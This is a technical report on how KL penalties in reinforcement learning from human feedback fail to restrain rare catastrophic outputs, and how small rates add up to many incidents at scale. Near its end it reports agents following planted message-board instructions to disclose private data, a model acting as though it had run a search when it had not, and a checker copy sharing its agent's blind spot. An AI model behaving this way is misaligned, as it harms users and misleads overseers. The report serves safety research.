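# Why KL penalties barely restrain rare catastrophic outputs, and what that means for models used at scale

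## What a KL penalty does and what this question asks

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers use the penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each one and shifts toward those that score well. Because the penalty limits an average over responses, it can stay small while the probability of a single very bad response grows a thousandfold. A model that answers billions of queries will eventually produce some very improbable responses, so the penalty's effect on rare responses matters.

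### The model, the reward and the divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of these probabilities over the tokens in y. The software generates a response by drawing one token at a time from these distributions, so the same prompt can produce different responses. This report treats the model simply as the probabilities it assigns to every possible response to each prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

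Fine-tuning by reward changes the probabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict their picks. They then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For mathematics or programming, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model.

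The reference policy, π0, is the model that training tries to stay close to, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The trained policy, π, is the model that comes out. The KL divergence between them is

D(π‖π0) = the average of ln[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)] over the responses y that π produces.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability ratio, the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of y. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise.

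Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Training moves both to 0.5. Then D(π‖π0) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. The order of the policies matters, because swapping them gives 0.37 nats.

A KL penalty subtracts β times this number from the average reward, where the developer chooses β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes β as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from π0. If B earns a reward of 1 and A earns nothing, the shift in the example raises the average reward by 0.4. The penalty for that shift is 0.05 at β = 0.1, which leaves a net gain, but 0.51 at β = 1, which outweighs the added reward. A KL cap instead forbids any divergence above a set limit, no matter how much reward it would bring.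 A cap of 0.3 nats would stop B at a probability of about 0.39. In practice, the distinction between a penalty and a cap is sometimes less clear. For some runs, Ziegler and colleagues picked a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent per step.

### What the average runs over

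*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) writes out the full objective, which contains two averages. The outer average is over the prompts in the training set, and the inner one is over the responses that the trained policy π gives to each prompt. Both averages dilute rare changes. If training changed the model by 10 nats on one prompt in ten thousand and left it alone everywhere else, the outer average would be a thousandth of a nat. Prompts that never occur in training have no weight. The inner average weights each response by its probability under π, so even a large probability ratio adds next to nothing if π almost never produces the response.

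Nobody computes the inner average exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. Training code samples responses from π, looks up the log-probabilities of their tokens under both models and takes the difference as its estimate. A response that is never sampled does not affect that estimate. Faulty implementations can weaken the penalty further. Shah and colleagues compared four ways of using the estimate in training and found that only one moves the model, on average, in the direction given by the formula. Another, which puts the plain log-ratio straight into the loss, has an expected gradient of zero, so on average the penalty has no effect.

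A figure for KL divergence also needs a unit of text. The divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so the same drift per token gives a larger total in a longer response. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in one task and 10 in another, on continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the trained policy is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable under π as under π0. A response of 1,000 tokens reaches the same total at 0.01 nats per token. Many implementations apply the penalty at each token but give the reward once, at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Unless labelled otherwise, KL divergence here means the value per response, averaged over prompts.

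### What developers want from the penalty

Developers mostly justify the penalty as a way to protect the quality of ordinary output. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists other symptoms of training runs that have gone too far, including mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to a wildly wrong answer and sudden switches between languages.

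The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the statistical role of the KL term. The reward model typically learns from samples of a model near the reference policy, so it has little basis for scoring text unlike those samples. Without the penalty, training can settle on a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

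A KL penalty can also make training more stable. *APO* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, compared training with and without the penalty on a test of visual reasoning. The model trained without the penalty led for most of the run and then declined, while the one trained with it kept improving and scored better on general benchmarks throughout. Shah and colleagues found that a KL term can steady training when the responses come from an out-of-date copy of the model.

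Limiting an average makes sense for fluency, accurate rewards and steady training, because all three depend on typical text. But they do not guarantee acceptable content. In the 2019 project, for example, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training rewarded bad text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

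### Sentences and plans

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether the penalty also restrains what a model's output brings about. It starts from an old thought experiment about a device that makes a requested outcome happen by any available route. When its owner asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, the building explodes and throws her clear. The post suggests that such surprises should be less likely in language models, because modern training methods limit how far the probabilities of actions move, and a model will rarely take a drastic action that has not succeeded before. It concedes that one would really want to limit changes in outcomes, which is different from limiting changes in action probabilities. A more sceptical commenter's intuition is that the KL term works mostly from sentence to sentence, suppressing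 gibberish but doing little to regularize long-term plans, so a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in cheating on its task.

The reply offers no experiment, and taken literally it is too strong. A divergence between distributions over whole responses covers every plan that a response can carry out, since different plans produce different text. But a change of plan can add very little to the divergence. Suppose the reference policy follows each of two plans half the time, and the trained policy always follows the first, with the wording within each plan unchanged. The divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however long the responses are and whatever the plans lead to. When a model operates a computer, a single token may determine whether a command deletes a temporary folder or the user's files. The penalty depends on how improbable that token was, regardless of which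 files are lost.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a training method that rewards a response when its final answer agrees with the majority of sampled answers. Under a token-by-token KL penalty, changing only the answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning too, so training tends to collapse the answers and leave the reasoning in place. The proof is somewhat loose because it counts how many positions change but not how large each change is, and one large change can add more to the penalty than many small ones. Still, the paper gives the forum intuition a concrete mechanism, in which a response can keep nearly all of its text and reach a different answer.

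### Who still uses a KL penalty

The penalty remains standard in RLHF. Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 use a KL distance to a reference policy. But in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, he says that recipes for reasoning training often dropped the penalty to speed up learning. One reason he gives is that a program checking answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, states that the model's developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for models that work in a command-line terminal, sets β to zero. Lambert, who worked on it, adds that a small penalty had made training collapses less severe but lowered the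 reward.

Newer recipes instead try to limit drift from the sampling distribution, the one that generated the training responses. In large-scale training, one system generates responses and another updates the model. Their two copies of the model differ slightly because of numerical discrepancies and because the generating copy may be some steps old. *GLM-5* discards the training signal from any token whose probability differs between the two copies by more than a factor of two. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discard a token's signal when an estimate of the divergence is already over a threshold and the update would push the policy further away. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still frames the constraint as a divergence from the policy that produced the data.

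A limit of this kind controls how fast the model changes, but many small steps can still take it far from the original. It also isn't necessarily stricter about rare tokens. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rise in a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 as negligible, and treats looser limits on such tokens as an advantage because rare tokens are often exploratory. The threshold in *Tmax* is an absolute change of 0.1 in a token's probability, about a hundred times as large as that rise.

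Some developers of reasoning models have kept the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found it useful for stability and for keeping responses varied, and argues that the case for removing it applies mainly to models not already fine-tuned on examples. The paper periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference. With a moving reference, the penalty restrains only the drift since the last replacement.

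The question therefore applies mainly to RLHF and to the reasoning recipes that keep the KL term. The evidence comes from developers who publish their methods, so we don't know what the others do. Even when β is zero, the trained policy may end up close to its starting point. *RL's Razor*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favors solutions to a new task that have a small KL divergence from the original model. Relying on that closeness to prevent rare catastrophic outputs has the same problem as relying on a penalty.

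### One in a billion, one in a million

Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, and one kind of output, such as a command that wipes a company's records, could do serious damage. Under the reference policy, this output has a base rate p of one in a billion queries. After a round of training with a KL penalty, the rate rises to q, one in a million. The output is still far too rare for ordinary testing to catch, but the expected number of incidents has risen from one a day to a thousand. This change adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a nat to the divergence. The smaller of the two targets in the 2019 experiments, 6 nats, is about a million times as large. Can a penalty on the average help prevent such a change, and if not, what could?

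## How little KL it costs to make a rare output more common

Raising the rate of a rare output from one in a billion to one in a million requires a KL divergence of at least 0.0000059 nats, and some policy achieves exactly that minimum. Both facts follow from the definition of KL divergence, with no assumption about the network or the training algorithm. Let the rare event E be the set of all outputs that count as the harmful behavior, and let p and q be its rates before and after training.

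### Splitting the divergence at the event

Take a single prompt and sort every possible response into those inside E and those outside it. The probability of one particular harmful response y is the probability of landing in E at all, times the probability of y among harmful responses. That is q·π(y|E) for the trained policy and p·π0(y|E) for the reference. The logarithm of the probability ratio therefore has two parts:

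ln[π(y)/π0(y)] = ln(q/p) + ln[π(y|E)/π0(y|E)].

Responses outside E split in the same way, with (1−q)/(1−p) in place of q/p. The KL divergence averages these logarithms over responses from the trained policy, of which a share q fall inside E. The result is

D(π‖π0) = d(q‖p) + q·W + (1−q)·R,

where

d(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

Here W is the divergence within the event, which compares how the two policies distribute probability among harmful responses. R is the corresponding divergence for all other responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to build models designed to produce a rare event, so that its probability can be measured.

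W and R are divergences, so neither can be negative. Any policy π that produces E at rate q therefore has a divergence D(π‖π0) of at least d(q‖p). This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish two distributions (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017, *Fano's inequality for random variables*). Here, the transformation replaces each response with a yes or a no for whether it is harmful, and d(q‖p) is the divergence between the two resulting distributions. Someone who sees only the yes or no has less information than someone who reads the response.

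The earlier example, in which response B rose from 0.1 to 0.5 at a cost of 0.51 nats, is this formula with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5. When q is small and p is far smaller, the formula simplifies. The logarithm of 1−q is then close to −q, so

d(q‖p) ≈ q·ln(q/p) − q.

The formula takes the natural logarithm of the increase and multiplies it by q, the output's new probability. If an output becomes a thousand times more likely and ends up at one in a million, the logarithm is 6.9 and the product is 0.0000069.

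### The policy that pays only the minimum

The divergence equals d(q‖p) exactly when W and R are both zero. The trained policy then multiplies the probability of every harmful response by q/p and that of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p), so relative frequencies within each group stay the same. If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a billion to one in a million, these factors are 1,000 and about 0.999999.

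Philosophers call this rescaling Jeffrey's rule, a way to revise beliefs when evidence changes the probability of an event without making it certain. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) gives the formula and notes that, of all distributions with the required event probabilities, the result is the closest to the original in KL divergence. *Updating Probabilities* derives the same form, with one constant factor per event, from theorems Csiszár published in 1975.

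A language model chooses one token at a time, but it can in principle carry out a rescaling of whole responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how to convert a rescaled distribution over complete responses into next-token probabilities, by setting each token's probability to how often it comes next in the rescaled distribution. At every point in a response, the rescaling multiplies the odds that the response will end up in E by about 1,000. In ordinary text those odds are tiny, so next-token probabilities barely change. But if the reference policy would complete a half-written destructive command half the time, the rescaled policy almost always completes it.

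Computing that policy exactly is hard because it requires the probability of eventual harm after every partial response. Yang and colleagues point out that this means summing over all continuations, and that even GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. An actual training run changes shared weights and would not reach that policy, so d(q‖p) is a lower limit on the KL divergence needed for a given rise.

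How far a real model's divergence exceeds the limit depends mostly on what happens outside E. Suppose training raises the harmful rate to one in a million and also collapses the harmful responses onto one of 22,000 equally likely forms. W is then about 10 nats, but the identity multiplies it by q, so it adds only 0.00001 nats, raising the total from 0.000006 to 0.000016. Changes to harmless responses get almost full weight. If the same training also shifted those responses by 0.1 nats, that shift would make up nearly all of the divergence. A penalty would discourage the shift, but a policy could reduce its penalty by removing the shift and keeping the harm.

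### What different increases cost

The table starts from a base rate of one in a billion and gives the minimum cost of reaching various higher rates.

| Raised rate q | Probability ratio q/p | Minimum KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.000000014 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.0000059 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.0128 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.151 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | 1.75 |
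| 1 in 2 | 500 million | 9.67 |
| Every response | 1 billion | 20.7 |

Even casual testing would catch a model that did the harmful thing in one response out of a hundred, yet reaching that rate takes 0.15 nats of KL, a fortieth of the 6-nat target in the 2019 experiments. The KL values in the first two rows are too small to matter in any training run. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the rise to one in a million is about 0.0000006 units of reward. If training has already reached its KL cap, it can make room for that rise by giving up a millionth of its other changes.

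Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model much further than this. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports KL divergences from the base model of 0.0064 and 0.95 at the first generated token alone. Later tokens can only add to the divergence, so the total for a whole response is at least as large. Even the smaller figure is about a thousand times the KL divergence needed to raise an output's probability from one in a billion to one in a million.

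A developer also wouldn't notice the change by watching the measured divergence. Suppose the log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 3 nats across responses. The average over a batch of 1,000 responses then has a standard error of roughly 0.1 nats, about 16,000 times the divergence the change adds. If one of the sampled responses were harmful, its log-ratio would be about ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which is unremarkable in a model that has drifted by 6 nats on average.

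Yang and colleagues compute the divergence over the full vocabulary at each token, instead of using only the probability of the token the model sampled. This reduces the noise in the estimate and counts harmful tokens even when the model never samples them. But the expected total divergence does not change, and a rare token still contributes very little to it.

### What a KL budget rules out

The same algebra gives an upper limit on q for a given budget. Expand the minimum cost as

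d(q‖p) = q·ln(1/p) + (1−q)·ln(1/(1−p)) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q·ln(q) − (1−q)·ln(1−q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The entropy is never more than ln 2, which it reaches when q is one half, and the middle term is never negative. If the divergence may not exceed K, then q·ln(1/p) − ln 2 cannot exceed K either, and so

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive this bound as the simplest of a family that generalizes Fano's inequality, a standard information theory result about error rates.

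For a budget of 10 nats and an event that the reference policy produces once in a trillion responses, the bound gives q ≤ 10.69/27.63, or about 0.39. This bound is nearly tight, since solving d(q‖p) = 10 directly gives 0.386, and the rescaling policy reaches it. So a 10-nat cap lets a one-in-a-trillion output become more than a third of all responses. With a 6-nat cap and a base rate of one in a billion, the limit is about 0.32.

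For very small budgets the bound is too loose to be useful, because the constant ln 2 swamps K. At 0.0000059 nats and a base rate of one in a billion, it permits any q up to 0.033, when the true limit is one in a million. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a sharper inequality for such cases, which for small p reads

q ≤ p + √(K / ln(1/p)).

This brings the limit down to about 0.0005, still more than 500 times too high. Solving for q numerically is better in this range. The paper also has bounds for other divergences, some far stricter about rare events.

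To guarantee on its own that a one-in-a-billion event stays below one in a million, a KL cap must be under 0.0000059 nats. Training under such a cap could teach the model hardly anything, because the cap would restrict harmless behavior too. For example, if the reference policy opens half its answers with a summary, training could raise that share to at most 50.17 percent.

### Harm confined to a few prompts

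So far the prompt has been fixed, but the penalty in training averages over prompts. A harmful behavior may appear only when the prompt has some unusual feature, such as the name of a particular company. Suppose a share s of the training prompts have this feature, and the rate of harm rises from p to q on those prompts while nothing changes on the rest. The average KL is then at least s·d(q‖p).

The behavior can become certain on the affected prompts while adding little to the average KL divergence. If its base rate is one in a billion, making it certain gives a d(q‖p) of 20.7 nats on each affected prompt. The average over all prompts is 0.000021 nats if one prompt in a million is affected, and 0.21 nats if one in a hundred is, still well inside the usual KL budgets. A developer who measured the divergence on an affected prompt would see a very large number, but would first have to know which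 prompt to check.

Concentrating harm in this way requires more KL divergence than spreading it evenly. Always causing harm on one prompt in a million produces about the same overall rate of harm as a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt. The even spread requires 0.0000059 nats, less than a third as much, though the difference hardly matters when both amounts are this small. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that, in general, the average of the KL divergences on separate prompts is never less than the KL divergence computed from the average rates. So the upper limit on q in the previous section still holds when p, q and K are averages over all prompts.

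The difference shrinks further if the affected prompts were already riskier than the rest, as seems likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful output for one query at a time, and gives rates of around one in ten thousand as an example. Raising that rate to certainty adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence on each affected prompt. If one prompt in a million is affected, the average increase across all prompts is 0.0000092 nats.

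The share s is measured over training prompts. If a feature occurs in one training prompt in a million but in one deployment query in ten thousand, the behavior is a hundred times as common in deployment as in training, and the KL penalty is unchanged.

### Lowering a rate and reversing the divergence

The formula for d(q‖p) also covers reductions, where q is below p. Removing a behavior altogether takes −ln(1−p) nats of KL, which is almost exactly p when p is small. Reducing the probability of a harmful output from one in a thousand to zero takes about 0.001 nats, and reducing it from one in a million to zero takes about a millionth of a nat. The KL is this small because the removed probability is spread over all the other responses, which hardly changes their probabilities.

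So a KL penalty barely resists safety training that targets rare outputs. When such training stalls, the cause is usually something else. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to avoid toxic completions of "This man is a". They limited completions to two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of a list of bad words exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress, even though this version of the experiment had no KL penalty. Their explanation is that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples one, so the training signal disappears as bad outputs become rare.

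Zhao and colleagues found a trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs when they added a KL penalty. This is consistent with the calculation above, where p is the KL from removing the bad outputs and changing nothing else. A real update also changes the probabilities of harmless completions, which can add a lot of KL. The bad words may also have been fairly common at the start of training, in which case removing them would add more KL.

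The other direction of the divergence, D(π0‖π), averages over outputs drawn from the reference policy. (Terminology varies. Yang and colleagues use "reverse KL" for D(π‖π0), the direction in the usual penalty.) The minimum of D(π0‖π) is d(p‖q), the same formula with the rates exchanged, which is roughly q when both rates are small and p is far below q. Raising the event's rate from one in a billion to one in a million then requires at least 0.00000099 nats, about a sixth as much as in the usual direction. At q = 0.01 the minimum is 0.010 nats instead of 0.151.

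The reference policy almost never produces a harmful output, so the size of the probability ratio on harmful outputs has almost no effect on the average. The average is therefore about q, the probability that ordinary outputs have lost. It no longer includes the logarithm ln(q/p), so it barely depends on whether the reference policy produced the harmful output once in a billion responses or once in a trillion.

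D(π0‖π) becomes infinite if the trained policy never produces something that the reference policy sometimes does, so minimizing it discourages a model from abandoning whole kinds of output. Zhao and colleagues use this type of divergence to train a second model to find bad outputs, because they want that model to cover as many kinds as possible. But D(π0‖π) restrains new harmful behavior even less than the usual penalty does, and it penalizes the removal of old behavior slightly more. Lowering a rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion gives a divergence of 0.0128 nats in this direction and 0.001 in the usual one.

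### When the penalty does bite

Some outputs do incur a large KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly, using an automated attack that repeatedly swaps tokens, with a context of 133 tokens. The highest-scoring string had a log-probability of −1339.70 under the reference model, Llama 2-chat. That averages about 10 nats per token, or a probability of roughly one in 24,000 for each token.

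They then considered a policy that behaves like Llama 2-chat 99 percent of the time and outputs this string the other 1 percent. Here E contains just one response, and the approximate cost is

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats.

A divergence of 13.35 nats raises the average reward by less than 0.03, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only outputs from the top 1.6 millionths of the reference distribution, ranked by reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the strings they found do not let a policy get a large reward with a small divergence, the danger their theorems about heavy-tailed rewards describe.

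The example shows that a KL penalty can keep a model away from gibberish that happens to score well, but the penalty is large only because the policy produces the string in 1 percent of responses. If the policy produced the same string once in a million responses, the KL would be 0.0013 nats. That is over 200 times the KL from raising an event from one in a billion to one in a million, but it is still a tiny part of a 6-nat budget, so the penalty does little to prevent an occasional bizarre string.

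More importantly, a kind of behavior can be far more probable than any single string that exhibits it. Every long response is improbable word for word, even an ordinary one. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Small generated ten tokens, and the event was that the words "the", "was" and "village" appeared in that order, with or without other words between them. Any one of the 10⁴⁷ possible strings is likely to have a negligible probability, but the many strings that satisfy the condition had a combined probability of about 6 in a million. By the formula above, raising that event to 1 percent of responses would require a KL divergence of 0.065 nats. Raising Kwa and colleagues' string to the same rate would require about 200 times as much.

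The decomposition at the start of the section explains the difference. W is large when a policy concentrates on one exact harmful string, because the policy no longer produces the other harmful responses. But a policy can make a whole class of responses more common while keeping W near zero, by multiplying each response's probability by the same factor, however small that probability was. The relevant p is then the total probability of the class.

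Many harmful outputs that matter in practice belong to such classes. A command that deletes a company's records has to be valid, and instructions for a weapon have to be readable, so both consist largely of text that is likely under a language model. Suppose a harmful reply of 1,000 tokens is ordinary except for three choices, each of which has a probability of one in a thousand under the reference policy. The reply may have a log-probability of minus several hundred, but so would a harmless reply of the same length. If the harm can occur only through those three choices, its base rate is one in a billion, and the table gives the KL needed to make the harm more common.

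## How a small rate becomes many incidents

The expected number of incidents is the query volume N multiplied by the rate q. A billion queries a day therefore gave one expected incident a day at the base rate and a thousand at the raised rate. For some harms, the limit should instead be on the chance of at least one incident.

### Expected incidents and the chance of at least one

If every query independently has probability q of producing the harmful output, a day of N queries passes without an incident with probability (1−q)^N. The chance of at least one incident is therefore

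1 − (1−q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N·q).

When N·q is 1, the chance of at least one incident is about 0.63. With an average of one incident a day, 37 percent of days have none, 37 percent have exactly one and 26 percent have more. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* confuses the average number of incidents with the chance of at least one. For a million queries a day and a rate of one in a million, it approximates that chance as N·q, which is 1. The model does produce one harmful output a day on average, as the paper says, but the approximation holds only when N·q is far below 1.

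| Expected incidents, N·q | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

At the base rate in the example, the probability of a week without any incidents is about one in a thousand. At the raised rate, even a single day without one is practically impossible, and the daily count would usually be between about 940 and 1,060. Once a few incidents are expected, the chance of at least one is close to 1, so it is no longer useful for telling a bad model from a much worse one.

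The same arithmetic applies to a single prompt that many people send. *Estimating Tail Risks* put 313 harmful requests to small open models and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0 percent of them. If a request has a harm rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples is 63 percent.

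The rate and the volume must also be measured in the same unit, such as calls or tasks. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note that an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage, a task of 300 calls has a chance of about 3 in 10,000.

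### Adding up the KL over a day

KL divergence adds up over independent queries, as it does over the tokens of a response, so raising the harmful rate on every query requires a total of at least N·d(q‖p) nats over a day's N queries. In the example, that is about 5,900 nats, compared with 0.0000059 for one query.

Let M0 = N·p be the expected number of incidents under the reference policy and M = N·q the expected number under the trained policy. For a rare event,

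N·d(q‖p) ≈ M·ln(M/M0) − M + M0.

With M0 = 1 and M = 1,000, this gives 6,908 − 1,000 + 1 = 5,909 nats. The total depends on the query volume only through the two incident counts. It also measures how easily a day's log distinguishes the two models. One response carries almost no information about which model wrote it, but a log with a thousand incidents instead of one leaves no doubt. The log provides this evidence only after the incidents have happened, and only to someone who can recognize them.

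A cap on the day's total KL divergence would limit the number of incidents. The table compares a cap of 6 nats on the day's total with a cap of 0.000006 nats on each query, assuming a base rate of one in a billion. The two caps are equivalent at a million queries a day.

| Queries a day | Incidents under the reference policy | Most incidents under the per-query cap | Most incidents under the total cap |
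|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 10,000 | 23 |

The permitted number of incidents still rises with traffic under the total cap, partly because the reference policy produces more of them. Under the per-query cap, it rises in proportion to N. Training limits the average KL per query, and the budgets in use are far looser than the one in the table. A 6-nat cap permits a harmful rate of 0.32, which would mean 320 million incidents a day at a billion queries a day.

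Capping the day's total divergence at 6 nats is as impractical as setting a tiny cap on each query, because a billion queries would get only 0.000000006 nats each. The smaller of the two first-token divergences in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 0.0064 nats, would add up to 6.4 million nats a day. Penalizing the day's total instead of the average is also impractical, because a developer would have to multiply β by a billion, and the model would then learn almost nothing.

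### Harms that add up and harms that must not happen once

For some harms, the damage is roughly proportional to the number of incidents. Bad medical or financial advice is an example, since twice as many bad answers do about twice as much damage. A developer who will accept at most M incidents in a period needs

q ≤ M/N.

With a billion queries a day and a limit of 100 incidents a day, q must stay below one in ten million. The base rate in the example is a hundredth of this limit, and the raised rate is ten times the limit.

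For other harms, a single incident is intolerable, and the developer has to limit the chance that it ever happens. If that chance may not exceed δ over N queries, the formula for at least one incident gives

q ≤ 1 − (1−δ)^(1/N) ≈ δ/N for small δ.

The risk accumulates for as long as the model remains in use. At a billion queries a day, the model answers 365 billion queries in a year, so keeping the chance of any incident that year to 1 percent requires a rate below about one in 36 trillion per query. If the reference policy's rate is one in a billion, it is already about 36,000 times too high. Even a KL penalty strong enough to prevent any change from the reference policy would leave an expected 365 incidents a year, so the developer would need a safer reference policy or another safeguard.

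A reference policy that met the requirement would have an expected 0.01 incidents a year. Raising that to one a year, which makes the chance of at least one incident 63 percent, requires about 3.6 nats of KL over the whole year, or a hundred-billionth of a nat per query. Capping the year's total at 6 nats would still allow this increase, so a cap on the total cannot reliably prevent a first incident, though it can prevent thousands of additional ones.

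The same event can belong to either group, depending on who bears the harm. Yang and colleagues list several harms that an agent could cause in a single run, including deleting a production database and making an irreversible financial transaction. One such incident may put the company that loses its database out of business. For a developer with millions of customers, such losses add up across customers, much as accidents do for an insurer. An agent that took control of systems far beyond its task could cause harm that can't be counted this way.

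Yang and colleagues also warn that a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times when over a billion people run agents. If each person ran one task, the expected number of failures would be only about one. It grows because people run agents repeatedly, so a forecast needs to include how many tasks each user runs, as well as how many users there are.

### When failures come together

The expected number of incidents is N·q, where q is the average rate, whether or not failures are independent. But correlation changes how the incidents are spread over time. If there are a thousand incidents a day on average and failures are independent, every day has about a thousand. But suppose they all come from one line of instructions that an app adds to its users' requests. On one day in a thousand, the app sends a million requests containing that line, and all of them fail. The average is still a thousand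 a day, but all million incidents happen on one day and the other 999 days have none.

Failures can stay correlated for longer when they come from the model version itself. Suppose one training run in a thousand produced a model with a harmful rate of one in a thousand, and the others stayed at the base rate. The average over possible runs would again be about a thousand incidents a day, but the developer's model would cause either about one a day or a million a day until someone withdrew it. Waiting does not average out this risk, because every query goes to the same model.

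At a fixed average rate, this clustering makes an incident on any given day less likely. If incidents average one a day and occur independently, 63 percent of days have at least one. If they come in groups of a hundred, about 1 percent of days do. Clustering is better when the first incident does most of the damage. It is worse when damage grows faster than the number of incidents, for example if thousands of companies lose their records on the same afternoon and need the same few specialists to restore them. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish clustered incidents from independent ones, because it averages a separate quantity for each prompt and has no term for whether many queries fail together.

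Some evidence supports each kind of correlation. *Estimating Tail Risks* finds that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording is not an attack. A widely shared template could therefore make harmful responses more likely for many requests at once.

Williams and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models produced hateful content, and found 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 also introduced a new failure, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Rates also varied from week to week within a version. The median variation within a version was larger than the median change from one version to the next, although the largest changes came between versions. Updates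 to the system prompt and other adjustments complicate the comparison, and users may have changed what they asked. Whatever the cause, a rate measured in one week may not hold in the next, so an incident count based on it may be wrong.

Copies of an agent share their weights and often their instructions, and they may read one another's messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task finds a simulated message board that urges it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of samples and followed its instructions in 52 percent. The newer GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27 percent and took none of the specified harmful actions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to elicit such behavior, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but they show how one message could cause many agents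 to fail together.

Shared weaknesses also undermine safeguards that use one copy to check another. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in a thousand tasks and an independent checker misses one such mistake in a thousand, a mistake gets through once in a million tasks. But if the checker is a copy that misreads the same instruction in the same way, the rate can stay close to one in a thousand.

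### What developers have measured in use

A billion queries a day is a realistic volume for the largest services. *Estimating Tail Risks* puts language model use at billions of queries a day, citing a news report about ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), cites over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. For its own estimates, it assumes a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. A conversation contains several messages, so conversation counts and query counts are not interchangeable.

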